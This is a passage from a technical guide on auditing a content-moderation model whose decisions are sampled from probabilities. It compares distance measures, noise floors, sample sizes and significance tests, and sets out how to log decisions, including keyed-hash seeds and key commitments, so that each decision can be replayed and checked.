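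In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) instead scored similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of JSD), and described their method as agnostic to the choice of metric. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from international surveys, some of which would be awkward for W1. One asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, not a moral issue, or dependent on the situation. It's hard to say where "not a moral issue" would go on a line between the first two answers.

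In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) found that only about 40 per cent of OpinionQA's answer sets have a clear order, so the Wasserstein distance (W1) may impose an order on answers that have none. They therefore added the Jensen-Shannon distance, which assumes no order and can include refusals, but they warn that it is sensitive to rare answers and can overstate differences.

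Merzlyakova and colleagues also report a composite, half W1 and half Jensen-Shannon distance, to balance the two concerns. This composite has no direct interpretation. For shift 1 it would be about 0.045, which is neither a share of decisions nor a number of steps, and two-thirds of it would come from the Jensen-Shannon half. The separate figures are more useful because they let Merzlyakova and colleagues see that the order of the answers and how finely the scale was divided mainly affected W1.

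Other papers from 2026 use different measures. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) uses only W1, for the reason Santurkar and colleagues gave. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) uses JSD and the related Hellinger distance as its main measures for opinion in Asian countries, and adds W1 to account for ordered answers. *UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can draw from known probability distributions. It reports W1 for errors in the tails and overall shifts, and JSD for errors in shape.

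The choice of measure depends on whether the options have an order. If they don't, as when a system assigns applicants to one of three equally good schools, TV or JSD is suitable, and TV is easier to explain. If they do, and the auditor can defend the distances between them, W1 is useful because it accounts for those distances, which TV and JSD ignore.

Moderation outcomes have an order, but the distances between them are debatable. If a label reduces a post's views by 20 per cent and removal reduces them by 100 per cent, the auditor could place leaving up at 0, labelling at 0.2 and removal at 1. Shift 1 would then have a W1 of 0.06 × 0.8 = 0.048, meaning that the average post would lose 4.8 percentage points more of its views under the model than under the target. A model that instead moved 10 points from leaving up to labelling would have a W1 of 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.020. With equal spacing at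 0, 0.5 and 1, shift 1 would have a W1 of 0.03 and the other model 0.05, reversing the ranking.

An auditor with no good reason to prefer one spacing can calculate W1 with several and check whether the conclusion changes. The platform could reasonably set its tolerance in TV, which is a share of posts and needs no spacing, and report W1 next to it to catch cases like shift 2. If the platform can also fail the audit because of a high W1, then W1 needs its own tolerance, set in advance.

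Some options, such as referring a post to a human, don't belong on the scale, because referral is no closer to removal than to leaving the post up. The auditor could include referrals in TV, or check the referral rate separately, as Santurkar and colleagues do with refusals. If the auditor did neither, a model could refer 30 per cent of group C's posts, against a target of 5 per cent, and still get a perfect score on the rest.

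### Errors in reporting

The most common confusion is between the Jensen-Shannon divergence and its square root. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020), a study of how people and models label pairs of sentences, uses "JSD" for the square root. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) uses the divergence without the root. Both give the range as 0 to 1, so readers can't use it to tell the two measures apart. Shankar and colleagues call their figures divergences in the text and distances in a chart.

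The base of the logarithm adds a second ambiguity. Natural logarithms give a result in nats, and 1 bit is about 0.693 nats. Shift 1 can therefore appear as any of four numbers:

| | Bits | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.0036 | 0.0025 |
| Square root | 0.060 | 0.050 |

Against a tolerance of 0.055, shift 1 would fail in one of these cells and pass in the other three. Software can make this worse, because the `jensenshannon` function in SciPy, a popular Python library, returns the square root of the divergence, computed in nats unless the user sets another base.

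The divergence and its square root also grow at different rates. Doubling shift 1, which moves 12 points from labels to removals, doubles TV and roughly doubles the square root, but multiplies the divergence by more than four, to 0.0156 bits. Someone used to TV will therefore find a small divergence too reassuring.

The scale of a score is also easy to misread. Shankar and colleagues describe all three of their measures as alignment scores, but a high score is good for the one based on W1 and bad for the other two. In their table, Llama 3.2 scores 0.95 out of 1 on W1 in Taiwan, but its JSD there is 0.88 with English prompts and 0.81 with Chinese ones. These figures are hard to reconcile if they cover the same questions, because JSD in bits is never larger than TV, and TV is never larger than W1 in steps. On a question with four options, a JSD of 0.81 therefore means a W1 of at least 0.81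 and a score of at most 1 − 0.81/3 = 0.73. The W1 score probably comes from non-religious questions and the JSD from religious ones.

The maximum value of a measure can depend on the number of answer options. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* measures how far a set of answers spreads around its centre. The largest possible value is about 0.46 with two options and 0.56 with three, so the study marks these maximums on its charts.

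Approximations can introduce larger errors. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, asked four language models for transport advice on behalf of 12 invented people, and had two other models score the replies from 0 to 4 on eight qualities. They compared the scores using W2, a relative of W1 that squares each distance moved, averages the squares and takes the square root. They calculated W2 both exactly and with a shortcut formula that assumes the scores are normally distributed, and report that the formula's result was about 47 per cent too low.

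That percentage seems to describe squared distances. For one model's advice on congestion pricing, the exact W2 was 2.204 and the formula gave 1.825, which is 17 per cent lower. The squares of those numbers differ by 31.4 per cent, which is the gap Rafe and Das list for that case. A 47 per cent gap between squared distances corresponds to a gap of about 27 per cent between the distances. The four models ranked in the same order under both methods, but an auditor who compared the formula's results with a fixed tolerance could pass a system that should fail.

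The formula is even less accurate with few options. For shift 1 it gives a W2 of 0.061, but the exact value is 0.245. Calculating the exact value for three options takes a line or two of code, so an audit of this kind doesn't need the formula.

### Summarising the distances over groups

The platform has five groups and so five distances, and the way the auditor summarises them can decide which of two systems looks better. These invented figures show the TV from the target in each group for two models:

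| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (12,000 posts) | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Group B (5,000 posts) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Group C (2,000 posts) | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Group D (800 posts) | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Group E (200 posts) | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Average, weighted by posts | 0.017 | 0.041 |
| Average, all groups equal | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| Worst group | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Groups within 0.05 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

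Model 1 does better on the weighted average and on the number of groups within a tolerance of 0.05. Model 2 does better on the worst group and slightly better on the average that counts every group equally.

The weighted average reflects the total number of wrong outcomes. At least 342 decisions a month would have to change for model 1 to match the target in every group, and 820 for model 2. But the average gives group E a weight of only 1 per cent, so model 1 could get every decision there wrong and still have the better average. The worst-group figure would reveal such a failure but ignores the other four groups. It is also the summary most affected by chance, because a small group can have a large distance from sampling alone (the noise floor).

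Of these summaries, the number of groups within tolerance is the closest to a verdict, but it hides the size of each miss. Group E counts as one failure for model 1 whether its distance is 0.06 or 0.60. Abaskohi and colleagues use a similar summary for their 448 problems. They take 100 draws from the model for each problem and count the problems where a statistical test finds no clear conflict between the draws and the correct distribution. No model passed more than 40 per cent of the problems. The test uses the largest gap between running totals, which is 0.06 for both shift 1 and shift 2, so it wouldn't distinguish them either.

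Real results also show how an average can hide a low score for one group. Santurkar and colleagues scored models against five political groups, from very conservative to very liberal. Two older OpenAI models, text-ada-001 and text-davinci-003, have almost equal unweighted averages, at 0.700 and 0.696. Their lowest scores differ more. The lowest for text-ada-001 is 0.688, with very liberal people, and the lowest for text-davinci-003 is 0.661, with very conservative people.

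The worst-matched group can also change when developers try to reduce the mismatch. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared three models with survey answers from 63 demographic groups in three countries. They then gave a Polish model, Bielik-11B, extra training on the five groups it matched worst. The training reduced the measured mismatch by 16.8 per cent, and all five groups improved. But elderly Chinese people replaced elderly Americans as the model's worst matches, and none of the original five groups remained among the worst. Rechecking only the groups that failed last time would have missed the new worst groups.

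Rafe and Das average the distances between every pair of their 12 invented people, which measures whether a model treats them alike rather than whether its decisions match a target. If all five groups on the platform had the shares in shift 2, this average would be zero, even though every group missed the target. If the groups had different targets and the model met each one, the average would be above zero.

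With only five groups, the platform can publish all five distances, each with its group's size and shares. For a dataset with 60 groups, such as OpinionQA, the auditor needs a summary and should report the worst group's distance alongside any average.

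## How many decisions each subgroup needs

Suppose the moderation model draws every decision from exactly the 20/30/50 target distribution. Group E has only 200 posts a month, so its log might contain 46 posts left up, 57 labelled and 97 removed. The total variation distance (TV) from the target would then be 0.03 by chance alone.

The noise floor is the average distance that sampling alone produces when the true distributions are identical. Averaging distances over many months doesn't remove it, because a distance can't be negative, so an error in either direction raises the average. The noise floor is higher for smaller groups, so a small group looks worse than a large one even if the model treats both the same way.

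### The noise floor

The standard error of an option's share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the option's target share and n is the number of decisions. For removals in group E, that is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 0.035. Sampling errors roughly follow a bell curve, and their average size, ignoring the sign, is about 0.798 times the standard error. The values of √(p(1 − p)) for the three options are 0.4, 0.458 and 0.5. Since TV is half the sum of the absolute errors:

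expected TV ≈ ½ × 0.798 × (0.4 + 0.458 + 0.5) / √n = 0.542 / √n

This gives 0.038 for 200 decisions and 0.019 for 800. Four times as many decisions halve the noise.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) has an even simpler floor. When two distributions are close, their JSD in nats is about one eighth of the sum of (q − p)²/p over the options, where q is the share in the log. The average squared sampling error of a share is p(1 − p)/n, and dividing it by p leaves (1 − p)/n. Over k options these terms add up to (k − 1)/n, because the target shares add up to 1. Therefore:

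expected JSD ≈ (k − 1) / (8n) nats

With three options and 200 decisions, the floor is 2/1,600 = 0.00125 nats, or 0.0018 bits. That is half the JSD of shift 1, which moved 6 per cent of posts from labels to removals.

| Group | Posts | TV | W1 (steps) | JSD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12,000 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.00003 |
| B | 5,000 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.00007 |
| C | 2,000 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.00018 |
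| D | 800 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.00045 |
| E | 200 | 0.038 | 0.051 | 0.0018 |

The same JSD formula follows from the bias of entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads over its options. Corander, Remes and colleagues (2022), in *Non-parametric Likelihood-free Inference with Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, use the fact that JSD equals the entropy of the two distributions' midpoint minus the average of their entropies. A sample tends to look less evenly spread than its source, and *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the average shortfall in entropy as about (k − 1)/(2n) nats. The JSD subtracts half of the decision log's entropy, so this shortfall raises the JSD by about (k − 1)/(4n). Half of the midpoint comes from the known target, so its entropy falls short by only about (k − 1)/(8n), which cancels half of that increase and leaves a bias of about (k −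 1)/(8n).

These formulas assume that the auditor knows the target exactly. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) gives a formula for comparing two samples, which replaces 1/n with 1/n + 1/m, where m is the size of the second sample. If the platform estimated group E's target from 200 human judgments, the JSD floor would double and the TV floor would rise by a factor of √2, to 0.054. The average measured TV for a perfect model would then exceed a tolerance of 0.05.

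Karasan and Hekimoğlu checked the formula on 10,000 simulated pairs of samples with ten categories, and it fitted closely. They give the size of each sample as 500, but the average JSD they report, 0.0023 nats, matches the formula's value for samples of 1,000. For samples of 500, the formula gives 0.0045.

Other measures of fairness have the same bias. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) finds it in an estimate of how strongly a model's output depends on group membership, and treats it as useful caution during training. In an audit, the bias would mostly affect the smallest groups and cause false alarms there.

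The table also assumes that every post in a group has the same target shares. If the shares differ between posts and the auditor uses a case-level target, the noise is slightly lower than the table shows. In the earlier example with satire and spam, people remove 20 per cent of one and 80 per cent of the other. A model that draws from those shares has a standard error for removals of 0.4/√n instead of 0.5/√n.

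### Correcting for noise

The auditor can use simulation instead of the formulas. A program draws 200 decisions from 20/30/50, computes their TV from the target, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The average TV will be about 0.038. Nearly a quarter of the simulated months will exceed 0.05, and about one in 20 will exceed 0.075. The auditor can then see whether group E's real distance is unusual for a model that matches the target. For a case-level target, the program should draw each post's decision from that post's own target shares.

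With so few options, the auditor can avoid simulation. A sample of 200 decisions among three options can produce 20,301 different sets of counts (Corander and colleagues give the formula), and a computer can work out the exact probability of each one in moments.

A permutation test suits a target that comes from a sample of human judgments. Suppose the auditor has 200 model decisions and 400 human ones. A program pools all 600, shuffles them, splits them into new sets of 200 and 400, and measures the distance between the sets. It does this 999 times. If the model and the people share one distribution, it makes no difference which decisions came from whom, so the distance between the original sets should be similar to the distances after shuffling. If fewer than 50 of the 999 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original one, the mismatch is significant at the 5 per cent level.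 The two samples need the same mix of posts, or else the program must shuffle within each type of post.

Abaskohi and colleagues used 999 shuffles of this kind to correct the Wasserstein distance (W1) in their tests of how well language models draw random values. They reported how many standard deviations the real distance lay above the shuffled average. An ordinary random number generator, drawing from the correct distribution, scored about −0.08, so the correction worked. Its uncorrected JSD was 0.02 instead of zero. (They computed JSD from smoothed curves, so that figure doesn't follow the formula above.)

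Subtracting the noise floor from the measured distance overcorrects TV when there is a real mismatch. With 200 decisions, a model with shift 1 has a true TV of 0.06 and an average measured TV of about 0.072. Subtracting the floor of 0.038 leaves 0.034, little more than half the true distance. Noise adds less than the floor here because sampling error can shrink a real gap as well as widen it. Subtraction works much better for JSD, which behaves like a sum of squares. The average measured JSD for shift 1 would be about 0.0036 + 0.0018 = 0.0054 bits, and subtracting the floor of 0.0018 leaves the true value. In a single month, the corrected JSD can still be far off, or even negative.

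Czolgowski and Iyasele ranked demographic groups by how badly each model matched them. They resampled each group's survey answers 1,000 times to put a 95 per cent interval around its W1 distance, on a scale from 0 to 1. The intervals were about 0.30 wide for groups of around 10 people and less than 0.05 wide for groups of more than 300. As the worst matched, they picked the groups whose intervals had the highest lower ends, so that noise alone was unlikely to put a small group among them.

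Czolgowski and Iyasele acknowledge that this can miss small groups with a real problem. That may be acceptable for deciding which groups to retrain a model on, but in an audit, group E would almost never get attention. Their intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because they treated the model's 100 answers for each group as exact.

### Detecting a mismatch

When planning the sample size, an auditor has to choose whether the audit should be able to detect a mismatch of a given size or certify that any mismatch is within the tolerance. Certifying usually takes more decisions.

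The standard tool for detection is the chi-square test, which uses this statistic:

X² = n × [(q₁ − p₁)²/p₁ + (q₂ − p₂)²/p₂ + … + (q_k − p_k)²/p_k]

With three options and a perfect match, X² averages 2 and exceeds 5.99 in 5 per cent of samples. An auditor who declares a mismatch whenever X² exceeds 5.99 is therefore testing at the 5 per cent significance level. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a real mismatch.

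A real mismatch raises the average of X² by roughly n times the sum in the square brackets, computed from the true shares. For shift 1, the sum is 0.06²/0.3 + 0.06²/0.5 = 0.0192. For shift 2, which moves the same 6 points from leaving up to removal, it is 0.06²/0.2 + 0.06²/0.5 = 0.0252. The increase needed for 80 per cent power, calculated with statistical software, is 9.635. Dividing this increase by the sum gives the number of decisions needed. For a significance level of 1 per cent, the threshold is 9.21 and the necessary increase is 13.88.

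| | Sum | Decisions at 5% significance | Decisions at 1% significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift 1 | 0.0192 | 502 | 723 |
| Shift 2 | 0.0252 | 382 | 551 |

Shift 2 needs fewer decisions because chi-square gives more weight to changes in rarer options. The stricter level suits an audit of five groups, since five separate tests at 5 per cent would raise at least one false alarm in about 23 per cent of months even if every group matched the target.

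All four figures assume independent decisions and an exactly known target. If the target for shift 1 were estimated from 1,000 human judgments on different posts, the auditor would need about 1,008 decisions instead of 502, because 1/1,008 + 1/1,000 is about 1/502. With 502 or fewer human judgments, no number of model decisions would give 80 per cent power.

Group E's 200 posts give only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting shift 1, so the test would miss it in most months. A pass based on little data can be very misleading. In tests by Abaskohi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 97.8 per cent of the time when it made 2 draws per test, but 4.7 per cent when it made 100.

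Karasan and Hekimoğlu measured power by simulation, using samples from two bell curves whose centres were a quarter of a standard deviation apart. With 200 observations in each sample, a test based on JSD detected the difference 27 per cent of the time and one based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) 32 per cent of the time. With 1,000 in each, both detected it about 97 per cent of the time. KL's advantage in small samples probably came partly from a looser test, since it raised false alarms 6.1 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent for JSD. The measured power of the JSD test fell slightly between samples of 600 and samples of 800, when it should have risen, so the figures are rough.

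The chi-square approximation also needs enough cases in every category. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 5 expected observations in each category, preferably 10, and at least 400 observations in each sample. Group E has 40 expected posts in its rarest category, well above 10, but fewer than 400 posts in total. If the platform added a referral option with a target of 0.5 per cent, group E would expect only one referral a month, and a group would need 1,000 posts to expect 5. For such cases, Karasan and Hekimoğlu suggest merging categories or using permutation tests.

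For large groups, the chi-square test has the opposite problem: it detects shifts small enough for the platform to tolerate. With 12,000 posts, it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of only 1.2 percentage points from labels to removals in group A, although the platform tolerates 5. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, object to tests of exact equality because real distributions are rarely known precisely and these tests come with no guarantee for distributions that are close but not identical.

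### Certifying a match

To certify a group, the auditor starts by assuming that it is outside the tolerance and looks for evidence against that. For removals, where the target is 50 per cent and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the auditor can compute a 90 per cent confidence interval for the true share and pass the group only if the whole interval lies between 45 and 55 per cent. A group whose true share is outside that range then has at most about a 5 per cent chance of passing.

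The interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the measured share. If the true share is exactly 50 per cent, the number of decisions that gives an 80 per cent chance of passing is:

n = 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.05² ≈ 857

The figure 1.282 comes from splitting the 20 per cent chance of failure equally between measured shares that are too high and too low.

A model that is slightly off needs many more decisions. If it really removes 53 per cent of posts, it is within the tolerance, but only 0.02 remains between its true share and the limit. Almost all failures are now on one side, so 0.842 replaces 1.282:

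n = 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.02² ≈ 3,860

A group also needs at least 271 decisions to pass. If n is below 0.25 × 1.645²/0.05², or about 270.6, the interval around a measured share of exactly 50 per cent extends more than 0.05 on each side, so even that share can't pass the requirement that the interval fit between 45 and 55 per cent.

| Group | Posts | Shift from labels to removals with an 80% chance of detection | Chance of certifying removals, true gap 0 | Chance of certifying removals, true gap 0.03 |
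|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12,000 | 1.2 points | over 99% | over 99% |
| B | 5,000 | 1.9 points | over 99% | 88% |
| C | 2,000 | 3.0 points | over 99% | 56% |
| D | 800 | 4.8 points | 76% | 30% |
| E | 200 | 9.5 points | 0% | 0% |

An auditor who looked only for evidence of a mismatch would usually clear group E, because small samples rarely provide such evidence. The platform would therefore benefit from having little data. Requiring certification gives the platform a reason to collect more, because one month's posts can never be enough to clear group E.

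These calculations cover only removals. With three options, TV equals the largest of the three absolute differences, so certifying a TV of at most 0.05 means certifying that each difference is at most 0.05. Removals are the hardest to certify, because a share near 50 per cent has the largest standard error. With 857 decisions and a perfect match, the chance that all three options pass is about 73 per cent. The risk of wrongly passing a group doesn't rise, because a group outside the tolerance on any option still has to pass the check for that option.

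### What the theory adds

Theoretical computer scientists have worked out how the number of samples needed depends on the number of options k and the smallest distance ε worth detecting. Their results leave out constant factors, so they don't give actual sample sizes.

*Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) gives a rate on the order of k/ε² samples for learning a distribution, which means estimating all its shares to within a TV of ε. *Efficient average-case population recovery in the presence of insertions and deletions* (2019) adds a factor of log(1/γ) to keep the chance of failure to at most γ.

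Identity testing checks only whether a distribution equals a known target or differs from it by at least ε. According to Canonne and colleagues, the number of samples it needs scales as √k/ε², where k is the number of options. With 10,000 options, √k is 100, so testing needs about a hundredth as many samples as estimating each option's share.

Tolerant testing is closer to certification. It separates distributions within ε₁ of the target from those at least ε₂ away. Canonne and colleagues show that, apart from a factor of at most log k, the number of samples grows as:

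√k/ε₂² + (k/log k) × the larger of ε₁/ε₂² and (ε₁/ε₂²)²

If ε₁ is zero, only the identity-testing term remains. If ε₁ is half of ε₂, the number of samples grows as k/log k instead of √k. For 10,000 options, k/log k is about 1,086 and √k is 100, so a test that accepts imperfect systems needs roughly 11 times as many samples, ignoring constants.

These differences hardly matter for three options, because √k is about 1.7 and k is 3, and the omitted constants could easily outweigh that gap. The platform should use the direct calculations, which include the constants. The differences would matter more for a system that spreads orders over thousands of suppliers, where estimating every share might be impossible but a test of the whole distribution could still work. The rates confirm that sample size grows with the inverse square of the distance, so halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number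 of decisions needed for a perfect model.

### Decisions that aren't independent

Every sample size so far counts each decision as a separate piece of evidence. In practice some users post many times, and a model that misjudges one of a user's posts may misjudge the others in the same way. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × r

Here b is the number of decisions per user, and r is the correlation between two decisions about the same user. The effective sample size is the total number of decisions divided by the design effect. The earlier example of ten moderators used the same formula.

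Suppose group C's 2,000 posts come from 200 users with 10 posts each, and r is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 2,000 posts give about as much information as 1,053 independent ones. The number of decisions needed rises by the same factor. Detecting shift 1 takes 954 decisions instead of 502, and certifying a perfect match on removals takes about 1,630 instead of 857. The noise floor for TV rises by √1.9, from 0.012 to 0.017.

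Very active users reduce the effective sample size more than the average number of posts per user suggests. If one account wrote 1,000 of the 2,000 posts and 1,000 other accounts wrote one each, the average would be about two posts per account, for which the formula gives a design effect of only 1.1. When users write different numbers of posts, b should be the sum of the squared numbers of posts divided by their total, which here is 1,001,000/2,000 = 500.5. The design effect is then about 51, so the 2,000 posts give only as much information as about 39 independent ones.

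The effect of repeat submissions depends on how the system makes decisions. Suppose group E's 200 posts are 20 texts, each posted 10 times. If the model has a fixed answer for each text, all 10 copies get the same decision, so r is 1, the design effect is 10, and the log contains only 20 independent decisions. If the sampler draws afresh for every copy, all 200 draws are independent, and a case-level target already accounts for the repeated texts. If the sampler derives its seed from the text, every copy gets the same random number and therefore the same decision, as with a fixed answer.

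The auditor can estimate r from the log, but a group as small as E gives a poor estimate, so an estimate from all groups together may be more reliable. The auditor can also avoid needing r by resampling whole accounts instead of single posts, but this works badly when one or two accounts dominate the group.

### Getting more evidence for a small group

The auditor could reach 857 posts for Group E by combining five months of decisions. With 1,000 independent posts, a model that perfectly matched the target on removals would have about an 87 per cent chance of certification. But the combined result would be a five-month average, which could hide a fault that began in the last month.

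If the system logs the model's probabilities, the auditor can check them faster by averaging them over group E's 200 posts and comparing the averages with the case-level target. This comparison involves no random draws, so for that month's posts the only remaining sampling error is in the target. It tests the model's probabilities but not the sampler. If the same sampler code handles every group, the auditor can test it on all 20,000 posts at once.

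## What to log so that a decision can be replayed

To test the sampler, the auditor has to repeat its decisions from the log, which is impossible if the log contains only outcomes. A replay runs a logged decision again with the same input, version and seed to see whether the same decision comes out. The record for one post might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Field | Example | What the auditor can check with it |
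|---|---|---|
| Case identifier and time | post-18231, 4 October, 14:07 | Whether decisions are missing or appear twice |
| Input, or a hash of it | Hash of the post's text | Whether a rerun uses the text that the model received |
| Model, prompt and software versions | Model 3.2, prompt 14, server image 88 | Whether a rerun uses the same system |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1; order: leave up, label, remove | Whether the settings changed the probabilities |
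| Logged probabilities | 0.2000, 0.3000, 0.5000 | Whether the model's probabilities match the target |
| Seed | 2,141,900,190 | Whether the draw came from the agreed source |
| Draw | 0.4987 | Whether the sampler picked the right option |
| Decision | Label | Whether the shares match the target |
| Later override | Restored by a moderator, 5 October | How much people changed the model's results |
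| Subgroup code | 7F3K, explained in a separate table | Whether each group matches its own target |

An auditor can do most of this without running the model. A program can check all 20,000 decisions in seconds using the logged probabilities and draws. Rerunning the model takes longer and may produce slightly different probabilities.

The log should contain the probabilities that the sampler used after all settings were applied. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes a setting called top-P, which keeps the most probable options until their probabilities add up to a chosen value and drops the rest. Suppose a model gives a 20 per cent probability to leaving a post up, 30 per cent to labelling it and 50 per cent to removing it. With top-P at 0.8, only removal and labelling would be kept, because their probabilities add up to 80 per cent. The model would then remove 62.5 per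 cent of posts, label 37.5 per cent and never leave one up. An auditor who saw only the original probabilities would find that they matched the target exactly.

The probabilities also need several decimal places. If they vary from post to post, rounding the cumulative shares to two decimals moves each of the two boundaries between options by 0.0025 on average. About 100 of the 20,000 decisions would look wrong when replayed.

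A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text. Finding another text with the same code is practically impossible, so a matching hash shows that nobody has altered the post. But the model can't run on a hash, so the platform also has to keep the text to rerun the model.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service that produces a signed receipt for every answer from a language model. The receipt contains the model's identifier, the processor type, and hashes of the request and the output. The request specifies the software package, driver version, decoding settings and seed. The moderation platform's version field needs the same detail, because "model 3.2" alone doesn't identify the software that ran the model.

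The override needs its own field, so that moderators' later corrections don't count as the model's decisions.

The subgroup code refers to a table that the model and most staff can't open. The platform should fill in that table at the time of each decision. Otherwise, someone could later move inconvenient posts from group C to group A. Publishing a hash of each day's log and of the group table makes later edits detectable, because changing even one line would change the hash.

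### Giving each case its own seed

The simplest way to supply random numbers is to run one generator all month and give each post the next number in the sequence. The generator's state (its position in the sequence) then carries over from one request to the next. In the earlier example with seed 42, if a timeout made the system draw twice for the first post, the second post would get 0.275 instead of 0.025, and the sampler would label that post instead of leaving it up.

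To replay a decision from this kind of system, the auditor has to know how many draws came before it, including any that were never logged. Suppose the log is missing the line for the 5,000th post. In the replay, each of the 15,000 later posts gets the number that belonged to the post before it. About 62 per cent of them, or 9,300, get a different decision, even though the sampler worked correctly. The order of draws is even harder to reconstruct when several servers work in parallel.

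A keyed hash avoids this. It combines a secret key with a text and returns a number that looks random. The same key and text always give the same number, but nobody can predict it without the key. HMAC-SHA-256 is a standard version available in most programming languages. For each post, the system would work as follows:

1. It computes the keyed hash of the case identifier, "post-18231", with the month's secret key.
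2. It keeps the first 32 binary digits, which form a whole number between 0 and 4,294,967,295. Suppose the number is 2,141,900,190. This is the post's seed.
3. It divides the seed by 4,294,967,296 to get the draw, 0.4987.
4. It gives the draw and the model's probabilities to the sampler, which picks an option.

Each draw depends only on the key and the identifier, so the auditor can replay posts in any order, and a missing log line doesn't affect other posts. A retry after a timeout gives the same draw as the first attempt.

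If the platform decides on a post again, perhaps after an appeal, it can add a counter to the identifier, such as "post-18231/2", to get a fresh draw. The log should include every attempt, because if attempts 2 to 6 are missing and attempt 7 left the post up, someone may have kept drawing until they liked the result.

Every submission should have a new identifier, because an identifier taken from the text would cause the dependence described earlier for resubmissions.

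### Keeping the key secret until the audit

Anyone who knows the key can work out the draws in advance. Suppose the platform numbers its posts in order and an author gets the key. The author could wait for an identifier with a draw below 0.03, which would leave up any post with at least a 3 per cent chance of staying up. Such draws occur about once in 33 posts, so at 20,000 posts a month the wait would be a little over an hour.

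The platform should keep the key in a separate service and give it to the auditor only after the month ends. It can release the logged draws earlier, because they don't reveal the key or any future draws.

While the key is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the platform is using it. A platform that wanted to leave up an advertiser's post could try seeds until one gave that result, then log that seed. If the post has a 20 per cent chance of staying up, this takes five tries on average.

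Using one key for the whole month makes this much harder, but the platform could still choose a key that favours certain posts. Suppose it knows the identifiers of ten posts it wants to keep up, each with a 20 per cent chance of staying up. About one key in 10 million leaves all ten up (0.2¹⁰), and an ordinary computer could find one within minutes.

To solve this, the platform generates a long random key before the month begins and commits to it by publishing its hash. Nobody can work out the key from the hash, because the key is too long to guess. At the audit, the platform gives the auditor the key. The auditor checks that it produces the published hash, then uses it to recompute every seed. A different key would produce a different hash, so the platform can't switch keys after seeing the posts.

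For stronger protection, the auditor can publish a random number after the platform has committed to its key, and the system can add that number to every identifier before hashing it, so that neither side can choose the draws alone. The platform should still assign identifiers strictly in order, because it knows its own key and could otherwise give a favoured post an identifier that produces the draw it wants.

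EigenAI lets the client choose the seed. A receipt shows which seed the client declared, but a client could send the same request with ten seeds and use whichever answer it liked best. An auditor would have to look for the other nine receipts to notice this.

A commitment fixes only the draws, so the platform could still raise the probability of leaving up a favoured post. The auditor would have to rerun the model to detect this.

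### How far the boundaries move

The draw in the example is 0.4987 and the cumulative shares are 0.20, 0.50 and 1.00. The decision is "label" because the draw lies between 0.20 and 0.50, but the draw is only 0.0013 below the boundary with removal. If a rerun of the model lowers that boundary by 0.002, to 0.498, the same draw results in a removal.

A decision changes only if its draw lies between the old and new positions of a boundary. The draws are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so for small shifts the chance of a mismatch equals the total distance that the boundaries move. This is also the Wasserstein distance (W1), in steps, between the logged and the replayed probabilities. For 20,000 decisions, the expected number of mismatches is:

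| Shift in each of the two boundaries | Expected mismatches |
|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 0.004 |
| 0.0001 | 4 |
| 0.002 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 400 |

The acceptable mismatch rate therefore depends on how far the boundaries move. Eighty mismatches are normal if the boundaries typically move by 0.002, but suggest a fault if the boundaries move by only 0.0001. The auditor can calculate the expected number of mismatches by adding up the shifts between logged and replayed probabilities over all the posts.

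A few mismatches have little effect on the shares. Even if all 80 mismatches went in the same direction, the total variation distance (TV) between the logged and replayed shares would be at most 0.004. Random shifts would mostly cancel out.

### Why the same seed can give a different result

The seed fixes the draw but doesn't affect the scores the model computes. As the software developer Schmalbach points out, a seed doesn't identify a model's weights or its probabilities. The scores can differ between runs because of how computers add.

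Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives the example of a format that keeps three digits, in which 1,230 + 23.4 gives 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because each addition can lose digits, the order of the additions can change the total. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

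A language model adds up thousands of products to compute a single score. The operations it normally uses to produce an answer don't depend on which of a graphics processor's (GPU's) many parallel cores finishes first, and multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time. Thinking Machines Lab therefore argues that differences in the order in which cores finish, a common explanation for varying results, aren't the main cause.

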